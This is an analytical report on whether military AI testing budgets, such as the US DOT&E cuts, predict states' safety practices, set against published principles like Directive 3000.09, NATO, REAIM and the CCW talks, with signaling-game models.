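# Whether Defense AI Budgets Predict How Safely States Use Military AI

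## What would it mean for a budget to predict safety?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, steer drones and pick out targets. Many governments have published principles in which they promise to do this safely and lawfully. They also publish defense budgets, in varying detail, which show what they pay for, such as weapons, data centers, test ranges and the salaries of the people who check that systems work. In the United States, spending has recently diverged from the government's promises.

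On February 24, 2020, the US Department of Defense announced ethical principles for its use of AI. Under one of them, "Reliable", it committed to testing the safety, security and effectiveness of its AI systems "across their entire life-cycles". In April 2026 the department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, asked Congress for $112.4 million for the office that independently oversees its operational testing, down from the $336.1 million Congress granted for the year before. Total funding for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) would rise from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the table accompanying the request.

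This may be a broken promise, but the office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of ships and missiles as well as software. About $97 million of the $224 million reduction falls on live-fire testing, which examines how well crewed vehicles survive a hit and how lethal munitions are, according to HigherGov's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, an entry in a commercial database of Pentagon budget lines. Probably little of that work concerns AI. Congress has also not agreed to the 2027 figure. Whether the budget line predicts safety depends on how one defines safety and prediction, and on which of several budget figures one uses.

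### Safety posture

A state's safety posture is what it does to keep its military AI reliable, lawful and under human control. Outsiders can observe parts of it, some much more easily than others.

Rules are the first measure of safety to consider because governments publish many of them, including who must approve a weapon that selects its own targets and which tests must come before approval. Testing and staffing can be counted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that DOT&E had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The list of programs it oversees shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). These counts are crude measures, because the list shrank for several reasons and the number of programs doesn't show how closely each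 one was examined.

Waivers are harder to see. A rule that officials routinely set aside does not constrain them, so an observer needs to know how often they excuse a program from it. For the same reason, the observer needs to know whether the state holds back systems that do badly in tests or sends them to the troops anyway. Finally, the observer needs to know whether commanders in operations use a system only in the conditions for which testers cleared it, investigate its mistakes, and switch it off when it goes wrong. Much of this stays secret for years.

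A state's accident record depends on how much it fights as well as on its safety posture. A careful state that fights often may hurt more people by mistake than a careless one at peace.

Some predictions from budgets are also close to circular. Testing budgets pay testers' salaries, so a government that cuts its testing budget by two thirds will almost automatically employ fewer testers, and finding that budgets predict staffing shows very little. No budget line funds restraint in granting waivers, fielding systems or fighting wars, so a budget that let an outsider predict those decisions and that conduct would be far more informative.

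### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that budgets predict safety posture can mean three things. It can mean that states with larger safety budgets tend to have safer practices. It can mean that, within one state, a change in the budget comes before a change in practice. Or it can mean that someone who has read a state's principles can learn more about its likely conduct by also reading its budget.

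A budget can be associated with safe use without causing it. Wealthy democracies might both fund testing well and use military AI carefully because they have courts, auditors and a free press. If so, trimming any one country's test budget might not make its use less safe. A smaller budget could also be an early warning of less safe use without causing it, since a ministry that has already decided to loosen its rules may cut the budget before it changes them.

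Let S stand for safe practice, P for a state's published principles and B for its budget. Budgets are associated with safety if Pr(S | rich B) differs from Pr(S | poor B). They add information if Pr(S | P, B) differs from Pr(S | P). Suppose every state that published principles also funded testing, and no other state did. Budgets could then be perfectly associated with safety yet add no information, because knowing which states published principles would already identify the safe ones. The case for expecting more from budgets is that testing costs money, whereas any government can publish principles for free, which theorists call cheap talk.

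### From request to outlay

"The budget" can mean several figures, produced by different people at different times. In the United States, the president first sends Congress a request for a fiscal year that runs from October 1 to September 30. The armed services committees then write an authorization act, which sets policy but provides no money. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the act only "implies a level of funding". The appropriations committees write the act that provides the money. Under the Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without an appropriations act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the appropriations process explains. The Defense Department then obligates the money by signing contracts or otherwise committing itself to pay. The outlay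 is the payment itself.

The amount can change at each stage of the budget process. For fiscal 2027, the president requested $2.58 billion in ordinary yearly funding for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The House Armed Services Committee backed $2.44 billion, the Senate Armed Services Committee $2.58 billion and the House Appropriations Committee $2.54 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those gaps are small, but the gap for the test office is proportionally larger. The defense bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the office $127.4 million, which is $15 million above the request but still far below the 2026 level.

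Whether the test office's 2026 funding counts as an increase or a cut depends on the baseline. The Department of Defense (2025) requested $318.1 million in discretionary funds, which Congress grants in yearly appropriations acts. It hoped for another $98.0 million in mandatory funds, which come from other laws, in this case a reconciliation act that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Congress appropriated $336.1 million, and the department's plan for spending the reconciliation money gave the office none of it. A news account carried by ArcaMax therefore described an increase of about $18 million over the request, but the office received $80 million less than the department had sought in total.

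The split between discretionary and mandatory money can distort a comparison of AI spending with testing. For 2027 the administration requested $350 billion in mandatory defense funds, about $103 billion of it for next-generation technology and autonomy, including AI and low-cost autonomous systems. The test office's request is entirely discretionary. By late August, CSIS reported, the budget resolutions before the House and Senate included only $60 billion in mandatory defense money. If that figure holds and Congress does not make up the difference elsewhere, the ratio of testing to AI spending will be much higher than in the request, without any change in how careful officials are. The Senate appropriators' bill would make up some of the difference by providing as discretionary funds nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory, according to the Senate Appropriations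 Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*.

None of this is law yet. Congress opened fiscal 2027 with a continuing resolution, a stopgap that freezes spending at the previous year's level, which runs through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The Pentagon has worked under stopgaps in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years (GAO, 2026, *Defense Budget*). While one lasts, the department generally cannot start new programs or speed up production, so a delay in fielding an AI weapon may reflect a budget dispute in Congress rather than caution.

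The Defense Department can take years to commit the money Congress grants it. Under the House bill, it would have three years to commit most procurement money and two years for research, development, test, and evaluation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department may commit funds from the 2025 reconciliation act until September 2029 and pay them out through 2034. Officials can also move money between budget lines after Congress has granted it, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's published 2026 explanatory statement requires the defense committees' prior approval for shifts above a set threshold.

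Forecasters face a trade-off between early evidence and strong evidence. The budget request comes first and shows what the executive wants, but, like a promise, it is easy to make. Obligations are much better evidence of what the department chose to do, but by the time they are visible, the behavior being forecast may already have happened.

### What the money buys

A small drone might use software to find vehicles in a video feed and mark some of them as targets for a soldier to approve. RDT&E money pays engineers to gather images, train the software, and build and test prototypes. Procurement money buys the drones that go to units. Operation and maintenance money keeps them flying and pays for much of the soldiers' training, while a separate account pays the soldiers themselves.

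The boundaries between budget categories are less clear than their names suggest. RDT&E has eight activity codes, running from basic research to software pilot programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research spending. In 2025 the largest share, 37 percent of the main RDT&E title, went to upgrading systems already in service or cleared for full production. The code for software pilot programs covers buying, sustaining and modernizing software. So when engineers retrain the drone's target-finding model three years after it entered service, the cost may appear as research. The Congressional Research Service also warns that its totals for individual weapons can omit operating and personnel costs, including training for the soldier who approves the targets, on whom human control largely depends.

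Appropriators can also shift money between buying and developing. In August 2026, Defense One (2026) reported that House appropriators had recommended $9.2 billion less for procurement than the administration wanted and $2.2 billion more for RDT&E. More RDT&E funding does not necessarily mean more safety, because that budget title pays for new weapons as well as for testing them.

### Who tests, and for what

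Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. For the drone, engineers might check that it recognizes nine in ten tanks in a set of test images and flies home when it loses its radio link. According to HigherGov's *Development Test & Evaluation*, this testing helps program managers control technical risk and find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

Operational testing checks whether the system works for real users in realistic combat conditions. Ordinary soldiers fly the drone through smoke and jamming, over a road where farm tractors mix with armored vehicles and the enemy has covered its tanks with netting. A drone can pass the first kind of test and still fail this one. Software trained on clear daylight images may misread a tractor at dusk, and a tired operator may approve whatever the software marks.

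Any test's independence depends on who oversees it. The manager of the drone program wants it to succeed and has a schedule to keep. The Army therefore runs operational tests through a separate command, whose 2026 budget also reduced civilian staff and contractor support, according to HigherGov's *Support of Operational Testing*. DOT&E, which Congress set up in 1983, sits above the services. According to HigherGov, it approves test plans and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and a major program may not go beyond low-rate production, the small first batches, until the office has finished its evaluation.

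A cheap drone that the Pentagon buys through a fast-track process may never count as a major program. GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit requirements to ensure that DOT&E oversees such smaller and faster programs. Even a generous test budget might therefore not cover the systems where AI is advancing fastest.

### Evidence for and against

AI budgets would be associated with safety if states that spend more on checking their AI, relative to what they spend on building it, also grant fewer waivers and hold back more systems that fail. This pattern would have to hold among states with similar wealth and arsenals. If it disappeared or reversed among those states, that would be evidence against the claim. A reversal is possible, since a government may spend heavily on safety because its weapons have just failed badly. Few states publish enough detail for this comparison, and they count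 testing in different ways, so even a strong correlation would rest on a handful of cases.

A budget can give early warning only if it changes before practice does. Evidence for this would be a budget cut followed, a year or two later, by more waivers or by systems fielded with less testing. Cuts with no such change afterward have to count as false alarms. The researcher should also decide in advance whether to date a budget change from the request, the appropriation or the obligation, because with enough dates to choose from, one can almost always find a budget figure that moved first. The opposite finding would be that practice changes first and funding follows. This appears to have happened once already. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E in May 2025, nearly a year before the request that sharply cut its funding. In between, Congress objected to the staff cuts and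 gave the office slightly more than the ordinary request.

The best way to test whether budgets add information is to compare states with nearly identical principles but different safety budgets. If the state that spends less on testing later turns out to be less careful, outsiders could have learned something from its budget that they could not have learned from its principles. The case for budgets would be weaker if a forecaster who read only the principles did just as well, or if budgets were too opaque to read. Classified programs account for $58.7 billion of the Pentagon's 2027 RDT&E request, about a sixth of the total, and no outsider can tell how much of that money pays for AI or for testing it.

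## What have major states promised about military AI?

A comparison of budgets requires states that have made nearly identical promises, and these are easy to find. NATO's members and dozens of governments outside the alliance have endorsed principles that closely resemble the five the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

### The Pentagon's five principles

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, which governs weapons that choose their own targets, lists them in full. "Responsible" means that staff will use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. "Equitable" means that the department will take deliberate steps to limit unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology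 and can audit its data sources, design and documentation. "Reliable" means that the department will set explicit, well-defined uses for each AI capability and test it within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means that engineers will build systems that people can switch off when they behave in unintended ways.

The phrase "well-defined uses" matters because it gives auditors a standard to check against. If testers clear a drone to find tanks in open country and a commander sends it over a town, an auditor who knows the definition can point out that the commander is using it outside the tested conditions.

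The principles are department policy rather than law, so a later secretary could withdraw them with another memorandum. The Pentagon now keeps its original announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, in a "historical collection" on its website with a warning that some of the information may be outdated, but this notice does not revoke the principles. Directive 3000.09 still applies them to weapons, although the US government ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026 and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy stresses speed.

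### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09* in November 2012 and made only administrative changes to it, in 2017, before revising it in January 2023.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that marks vehicles and waits for a soldier's approval is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it fired on whatever its software marked.

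The directive permits both kinds. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force, but no provision requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. A commander might exercise that judgment by sending a weapon to hunt tanks in a particular valley, some time before the weapon selects a target.

The United States requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, and that test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. For the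 second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the reviewers require test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in service.

The directive exempts many weapons from review by these officials, including semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming equipment such as missiles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. Software that compiles lists of targets at a headquarters probably falls outside it, however many strikes result. The deputy secretary can also waive a required review in cases of "urgent military need".

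The testing duty is broader, covering autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however the Pentagon buys them and whether or not DOT&E oversees them. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, so on paper even a weapon rushed to the front has to go through realistic testing. For a cheap drone outside DOT&E's list, the service that owns it does the testing. Changes to a weapon after its initial operational test call for further testing, including checks that its critical safety features still work.

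How much testing is enough is a matter of judgment. The directive's glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what levels are acceptable.

The 2023 revision made these rules clearer but not much stricter. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the ethical principles, a decision flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Garamone (2023), writing for the Pentagon's own news service in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote that the core "remains unchanged". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, also found no radical change and considered the policy inadequate.

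Outsiders can read the rules but can hardly see how officials apply them. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 report that identified no weapon that had gone through the senior review, and noted that an official would not comment on individual systems. The absence of known reviews could mean that the services propose no such weapons, that every proposal fits an exemption, or that approvals are secret.

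### NATO and Britain

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The last five closely match the Pentagon's. As in the Pentagon's version, reliability means that systems have explicit uses and are tested throughout their lives, but NATO also lets allies rely on either its certification procedures or their own. Each ally applies the principles to its own forces, and the strategy created no inspectors.

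Britain published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Its principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The government also rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American standard, this wording leaves open how much involvement each situation needs, and it does not commit Britain to having a person approve every strike.

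Britain then wrote internal rules to carry out the policy. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence released in November 2024, instructs defense organizations to name senior officers accountable for responsible AI, assess the risks of their projects and assure systems throughout their life. An organization can name an officer by adding a title to someone's existing job, but assurance takes engineers, data and time.

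### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, the United States sought other states' support for its principles with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Few states endorsed the first version. According to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Washington then dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control because some governments thought endorsing it would legitimize nuclear weapons.

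The revised version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) appeared in November 2023 with 45 endorsing states besides the United States. Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among them. Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China did not endorse it, and neither did India or Russia. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

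The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), held in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, contains ten measures. One, which calls for testing systems "across their entire life-cycles", repeats the Pentagon's "Reliable" principle almost word for word. Others concern training, auditable documentation, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate a system. Endorsing states also promise to "release appropriate information" on how they implement the measures. Each government decides what is appropriate, and the declaration sets no reporting schedule or common format.

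At their first plenary meeting, in March 2024, the endorsing states set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Of these subjects, assurance most clearly requires funding because it involves testing, safeguards against errors and human override.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states endorsed the summit's Call to Action. China endorsed it, although Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* later reported otherwise. In Seoul in September 2024, 63 states adopted a Blueprint for Action. China, India and Israel attended but did not adopt it, and the organizers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

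The United States also dropped off the list of endorsers at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed *Pathways to Action*. A few weeks later RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements and noted that this was the first REAIM document endorsed by neither China nor the United States. By July the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Pakistan, but not India or Russia.

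The Dutch defense minister told Reuters that governments are caught in a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would like to limit military AI responsibly but fears falling behind adversaries that do not.

REAIM (2026) is more practical than its predecessors. It invites states and companies to write testing requirements into procurement, keep audit trails, report incidents and designate a national focal point such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also acknowledges that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it. But the commitments are weakly worded. States are to "promote" testing, "consider" risk assessments, and share information on their oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security".

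### Positions in the Geneva talks

Governments that stay out of these declarations still state their views in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The group of experts in charge works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. The group has still agreed that the law of war applies to such weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

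France and Germany want negotiations, and in September 2025 both joined 40 other states in declaring the group's draft a sufficient basis for starting them. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from a group that monitors the talks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, put the number of supporters at over 70 a year later. But Germany, along with Britain and Israel, had opposed blanket rules that would keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and bar them from targeting people, arguing that what the law requires depends on the context. France's armed forces minister said in 2019 that the country would not leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control.

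Japan and India favor a narrow definition, under which an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage targets on its own. They worry that a broader one would cover guided missiles. Japan has endorsed both the Political Declaration and the 2026 REAIM text, but India has endorsed neither. India has also questioned whether "context-appropriate human control and judgment", the compromise phrase in the Geneva draft, would apply at every stage from design to use. In October 2024, however, India's military published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, with reliability, safety and transparency among its principles. India's refusal to endorse the two texts is therefore weak evidence that it does not test military AI.

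In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning a very small set of weapons. The paper lists five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it runs without any human intervention, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, hardly any armed force would want it, so a government gives up very little by agreeing to the ban. China abstained in December 2025 when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons.

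Russia holds that existing law is enough. It wants an agreed definition before any discussion of regulation, and in 2024 it was one of the few states to resist treating weapons with unpredictable and uncontrollable effects as unlawful. It voted against a UN resolution on military AI that year, objecting that the terms were unclear and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states.

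The United States has moved closer to Russia's position in these votes. It supported the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed the 2025 one. Bruun and colleagues attribute this change partly to the new administration. The United States also voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a further UN resolution. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons.

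That majority failed to win a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at the CCW's review conference in November 2026 because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 parties instead told the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The United States argued for voluntary norms at the conference, although it had declined to endorse the A Coruña norms nine months earlier.

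### Comparing the promises

| What the text promises | Whom it binds | Can an outsider check? | Does it imply spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles (2020): responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable AI | Pentagon staff, until a secretary withdraws them | Partly, through audits and public test reports | Yes, for testing, documentation and off switches |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023): appropriate human judgment, realistic tests, two senior reviews | Pentagon staff; the deputy secretary can waive the reviews | The rules are public, but individual reviews are not | Yes, for testing, retesting, monitoring and training |
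| NATO principles (2021): lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable AI with less bias | Allies, as a political commitment | Hardly, since NATO has no inspectors | Yes, for testing and certification |
| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024): human involvement, risk assessment, assurance | Ministry of Defence organizations | The rules are public, but most project assessments are not | Yes, mainly for assurance |
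| Political Declaration (2023): ten measures, including testing and training | 58 states by the end of 2024, without legal force | Only as far as each state releases information | Yes, for testing, training and records |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action* (2026): testing, audit trails, a focal point | 45 states by July 2026, without legal force | Only as far as national security allows | Yes, though the verbs are weak |
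| China's working paper (2022): a ban on uncontrollable, indiscriminate weapons | Nobody, since it is a proposal | No | No |
| Geneva consensus principles (2019): the law applies, humans remain responsible, states assess risks | CCW parties, which already owe obedience to the law of war | Rarely, and mostly after an incident | Little, since they call for risk assessments but do not require tests |

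### Which promises cost money

To keep a promise that a target-finding drone is reliable, a ministry must write down what the drone is for. It must also pay for images that match that use, trials with soldiers as operators, and new tests whenever engineers retrain the software. A ministry that has spent nothing on any of this cannot have kept the promise.

A promise that people will remain responsible for strikes involving AI requires no new staff or equipment, because an officer who orders an unlawful strike is already answerable for it. A ministry could adopt the principle without changing its practices.

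Accountability can be expensive because investigators need logs of what the software displayed and what the operator did, and somebody must store and read those logs. These costs come from separate commitments to keep records, such as the audit trails, digital forensics and after-action reviews in the REAIM document. A state that promises only that humans are responsible has not promised to keep the evidence that would show which person was responsible.

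The Pentagon's other principles vary in how much work they require. Traceability requires documentation, while a working off switch requires engineering and a communications link that survives jamming. The "deliberate steps" against bias could mean building a large new dataset or writing a single memo.

China, India, Russia and the United States have all accepted the Geneva group's 2019 guiding principles. These affirm human responsibility, which requires no spending, and call for risk assessments throughout a weapon's design, testing and deployment, but they do not require testing. None of the texts above that do require testing has the endorsement of all four. The holdouts may have reasons other than the expense. Russia's stated objections concern forums and definitions, India has its own evaluation framework, and the United States did not sign the 2026 text even though its own directive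 then required more testing than that text does. In the Geneva talks, states broadly supported measures to reduce risk but disagreed about whether to make them binding.

States that promise to test military AI don't commit to a set amount of testing. The Political Declaration calls for "appropriate" testing, and the REAIM document calls for requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks". None of the texts sets a minimum budget, a minimum number of test hours or a maximum error rate for weapons in service. Two governments could truthfully report that they had tested a drone even if one spent a week on it and the other spent a year.

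## Why might spending reveal more than promises?

Most outsiders would trust a government that tested its drone for a year more than one that tested it for a week. That extra trust is justified if a government that cared little about safety would not have paid for the longer test. Economists and political scientists have studied similar questions since the 1970s, mostly about job applicants, insurance buyers and nuclear powers.

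### When talk is worth believing

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly change anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such statements can still inform people. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, while the company thinks either is equally likely. The company wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally wants the same thing, because a job that is too easy would bore her and one that is too hard would wear her out, she has no reason to lie and the company can ask her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she would claim high ability in either case, so the company should ignore the claim.

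Governments have more reason to be honest about military AI with their allies than in public statements. Suppose two allies plan a joint operation and one asks whether the other's drones can recognize its vehicles. A false yes could kill the ally's soldiers and wreck the operation, so the answer is probably honest. When the same government addresses the United Nations or the foreign press, it wants to look careful whether it is or not. Governments publish their AI principles mainly for audiences like these.

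*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little can give a believable answer, but only a vague one. Suppose a ministry's testing deserves a score between 0 and 1, an ally thinks every score equally likely, and the ministry wants the ally to guess 0.1 too high. The ally cannot trust an exact figure, because the ministry would inflate it. But it can trust the ministry to say "basic" when the true score is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above. The ally then guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A ministry with a true score of 0.25 wants the ally to guess 0.35. Saying "basic" leads to a guess 0.20 below that, and saying "strong" leads to one 0.30 above it, so the ministry truthfully says "basic". If the ministry wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and the ally learns nothing.

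Talk is generally more informative when the two sides want more similar things. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirms the theorem. Vague wording in a declaration could therefore carry some information if careful and careless states chose different vague words. When dozens of governments all endorse "appropriate" testing, the word does not distinguish careful states from careless ones.

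The principles are also promises about future conduct, and Farrell and Rabin ask whether someone who makes such a promise would want to keep it if the listener believed it. The Dutch defense minister has described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the speaker would not want to. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard is not credible.

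Military AI might instead resemble another of Farrell and Rabin's games, the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together and 7 each if they both catch rabbits. A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag does best by joining in, so a promise to hunt the stag is worth keeping if the other hunter believes it. The game theorist Robert Aumann still doubted such promises, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts the stag, and so would make the same promise. Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but suspect that talking would still help. Anyone who dismisses every declaration on military AI as empty is therefore assuming that governments are in the prisoner's dilemma.

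### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can easily send to announce its intentions, from indices, which are evidence of how it will behave. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, indices are hard to fake because they demand too much of the actor or are too much a part of what it is. Jervis was struck by how often states rely on signals that prove little. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, recalls Jervis's judgment that President Kennedy's moves in the 1961 Berlin crisis required little sacrifice and barely improved the American military position, and that the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba could have been a bluff.

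A defense budget contains both signals and indices. A request for more testing money is close to a signal, because it is as easy to make as a promise. Experienced test engineers and a test range with working instruments are closer to an index, because a ministry without them could not run a demanding test next year even if it wanted to. They show that the ministry could test well, though it might still ignore the results. Officials can also make an index unreliable once they know that outsiders are watching it, for instance by moving ordinary software debugging into a budget line called "AI assurance".

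Some evidence is hard to forge but can prove only a minimum. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of a pianist who can prove by playing that she plays at least this well, but cannot prove that she plays no better, because she may be holding back. A ministry has the same problem with its safety share, which is its spending on testing, assurance and safety research divided by its spending on the AI systems these are supposed to check. It can publish contracts and payrolls to prove that it spent at least $50 million on testing, but it cannot easily prove that it spent no more than $1 billion on those systems, because more of that money may be in classified accounts.

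Sobel's account implies that if states couldn't lie and all wanted to look careful, they would publish their test results without any rule requiring it. The most careful state would publish first, the next most careful would follow so that nobody mistook it for something worse, and so on until outsiders could treat silence as a sign of carelessness. Military secrecy prevents this. Even careful states have reason to hide the conditions in which their weapons fail, so outsiders can't infer carelessness from silence about test results. Budget totals reveal less to an enemy, and states publish them more readily.

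### Four ways to pay for credibility

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a message costly. They can sink costs by spending money they won't get back whatever happens. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, as when a president makes a public threat and expects voters to punish a retreat. Quek noticed that this distinction combines two questions: whether the state bears the cost now or later, and whether the size of the cost depends on what the state does next. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost, two of them new.

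Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, written for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate AI models |
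| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

A ministry that pays extra for a model its engineers can inspect gets part of that money back if they do inspect it, because each inspection takes less time. If they never inspect it, the ministry has wasted the extra money.

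A pledge belongs in the tied-hands row only if somebody would notice a breach and punish it. Outsiders can hardly check most published principles, so these remain close to cheap talk. Rosenstock (2023) similarly concludes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that an AI company's statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because its value depends on whether the company behaves ethically.

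Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z leaves a piece of territory. Quek varied the kind of cost X accepted in making the threat, and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

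| Kind of cost | Free threat | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at the low price. A small sunk cost did no better than a free threat, perhaps because people wondered why X had not paid more. For installment costs, even the difference between the free and the expensive threat could be due to chance. If the pattern carries over to safety, a token testing budget would be no more convincing than a pledge alone. It may not, since Quek's participants judged threats. The ratings also measure what people believed, not whether they were right.

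### A careful state and a careless state

Suppose that foreign governments cannot tell whether a state is careful or careless with military AI. If they believed it was careful, they would share targeting data with it and buy its drones, and these benefits would be worth $100 million to either kind of state. Each dollar of testing costs a careless state a full dollar, because it does not act on the results. A careful state fixes the faults that testers find and values the accidents this prevents at 60 cents per dollar spent, so its net cost is 40 cents.

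If foreign governments trust any state that spends $120 million, the careful state gains $100 million at a net cost of $48 million and comes out $52 million ahead. The careless state would bear the full $120 million for the same gain and lose $20 million, so it doesn't spend. Because only the careful state spends the money, foreign governments are right to trust it.

In general, let V be the gain from being believed, s the spending, a the careful state's net cost per dollar and b the careless state's. Only the careful state pays if

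a × s < V < b × s.

With these numbers, s must be between $100 million and $250 million. At $50 million both states would pay, and at $300 million neither would. Sobel calls the outcome in which the two kinds of state act differently a separating equilibrium, and the outcome in which they act alike a pooling equilibrium. Separation depends on the signal costing less for the kind of state that wants to prove itself, which theorists state more precisely as the single-crossing condition.

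Even when spending signals care, a careful state spends more than it would if others could see directly that it was careful. Sobel adds that when the worse of two types is very rare, pooling, in which both types send the same signal, may be the more plausible outcome. Among close allies who already trust one another, a small testing budget may mean only that nobody asked for proof of care.

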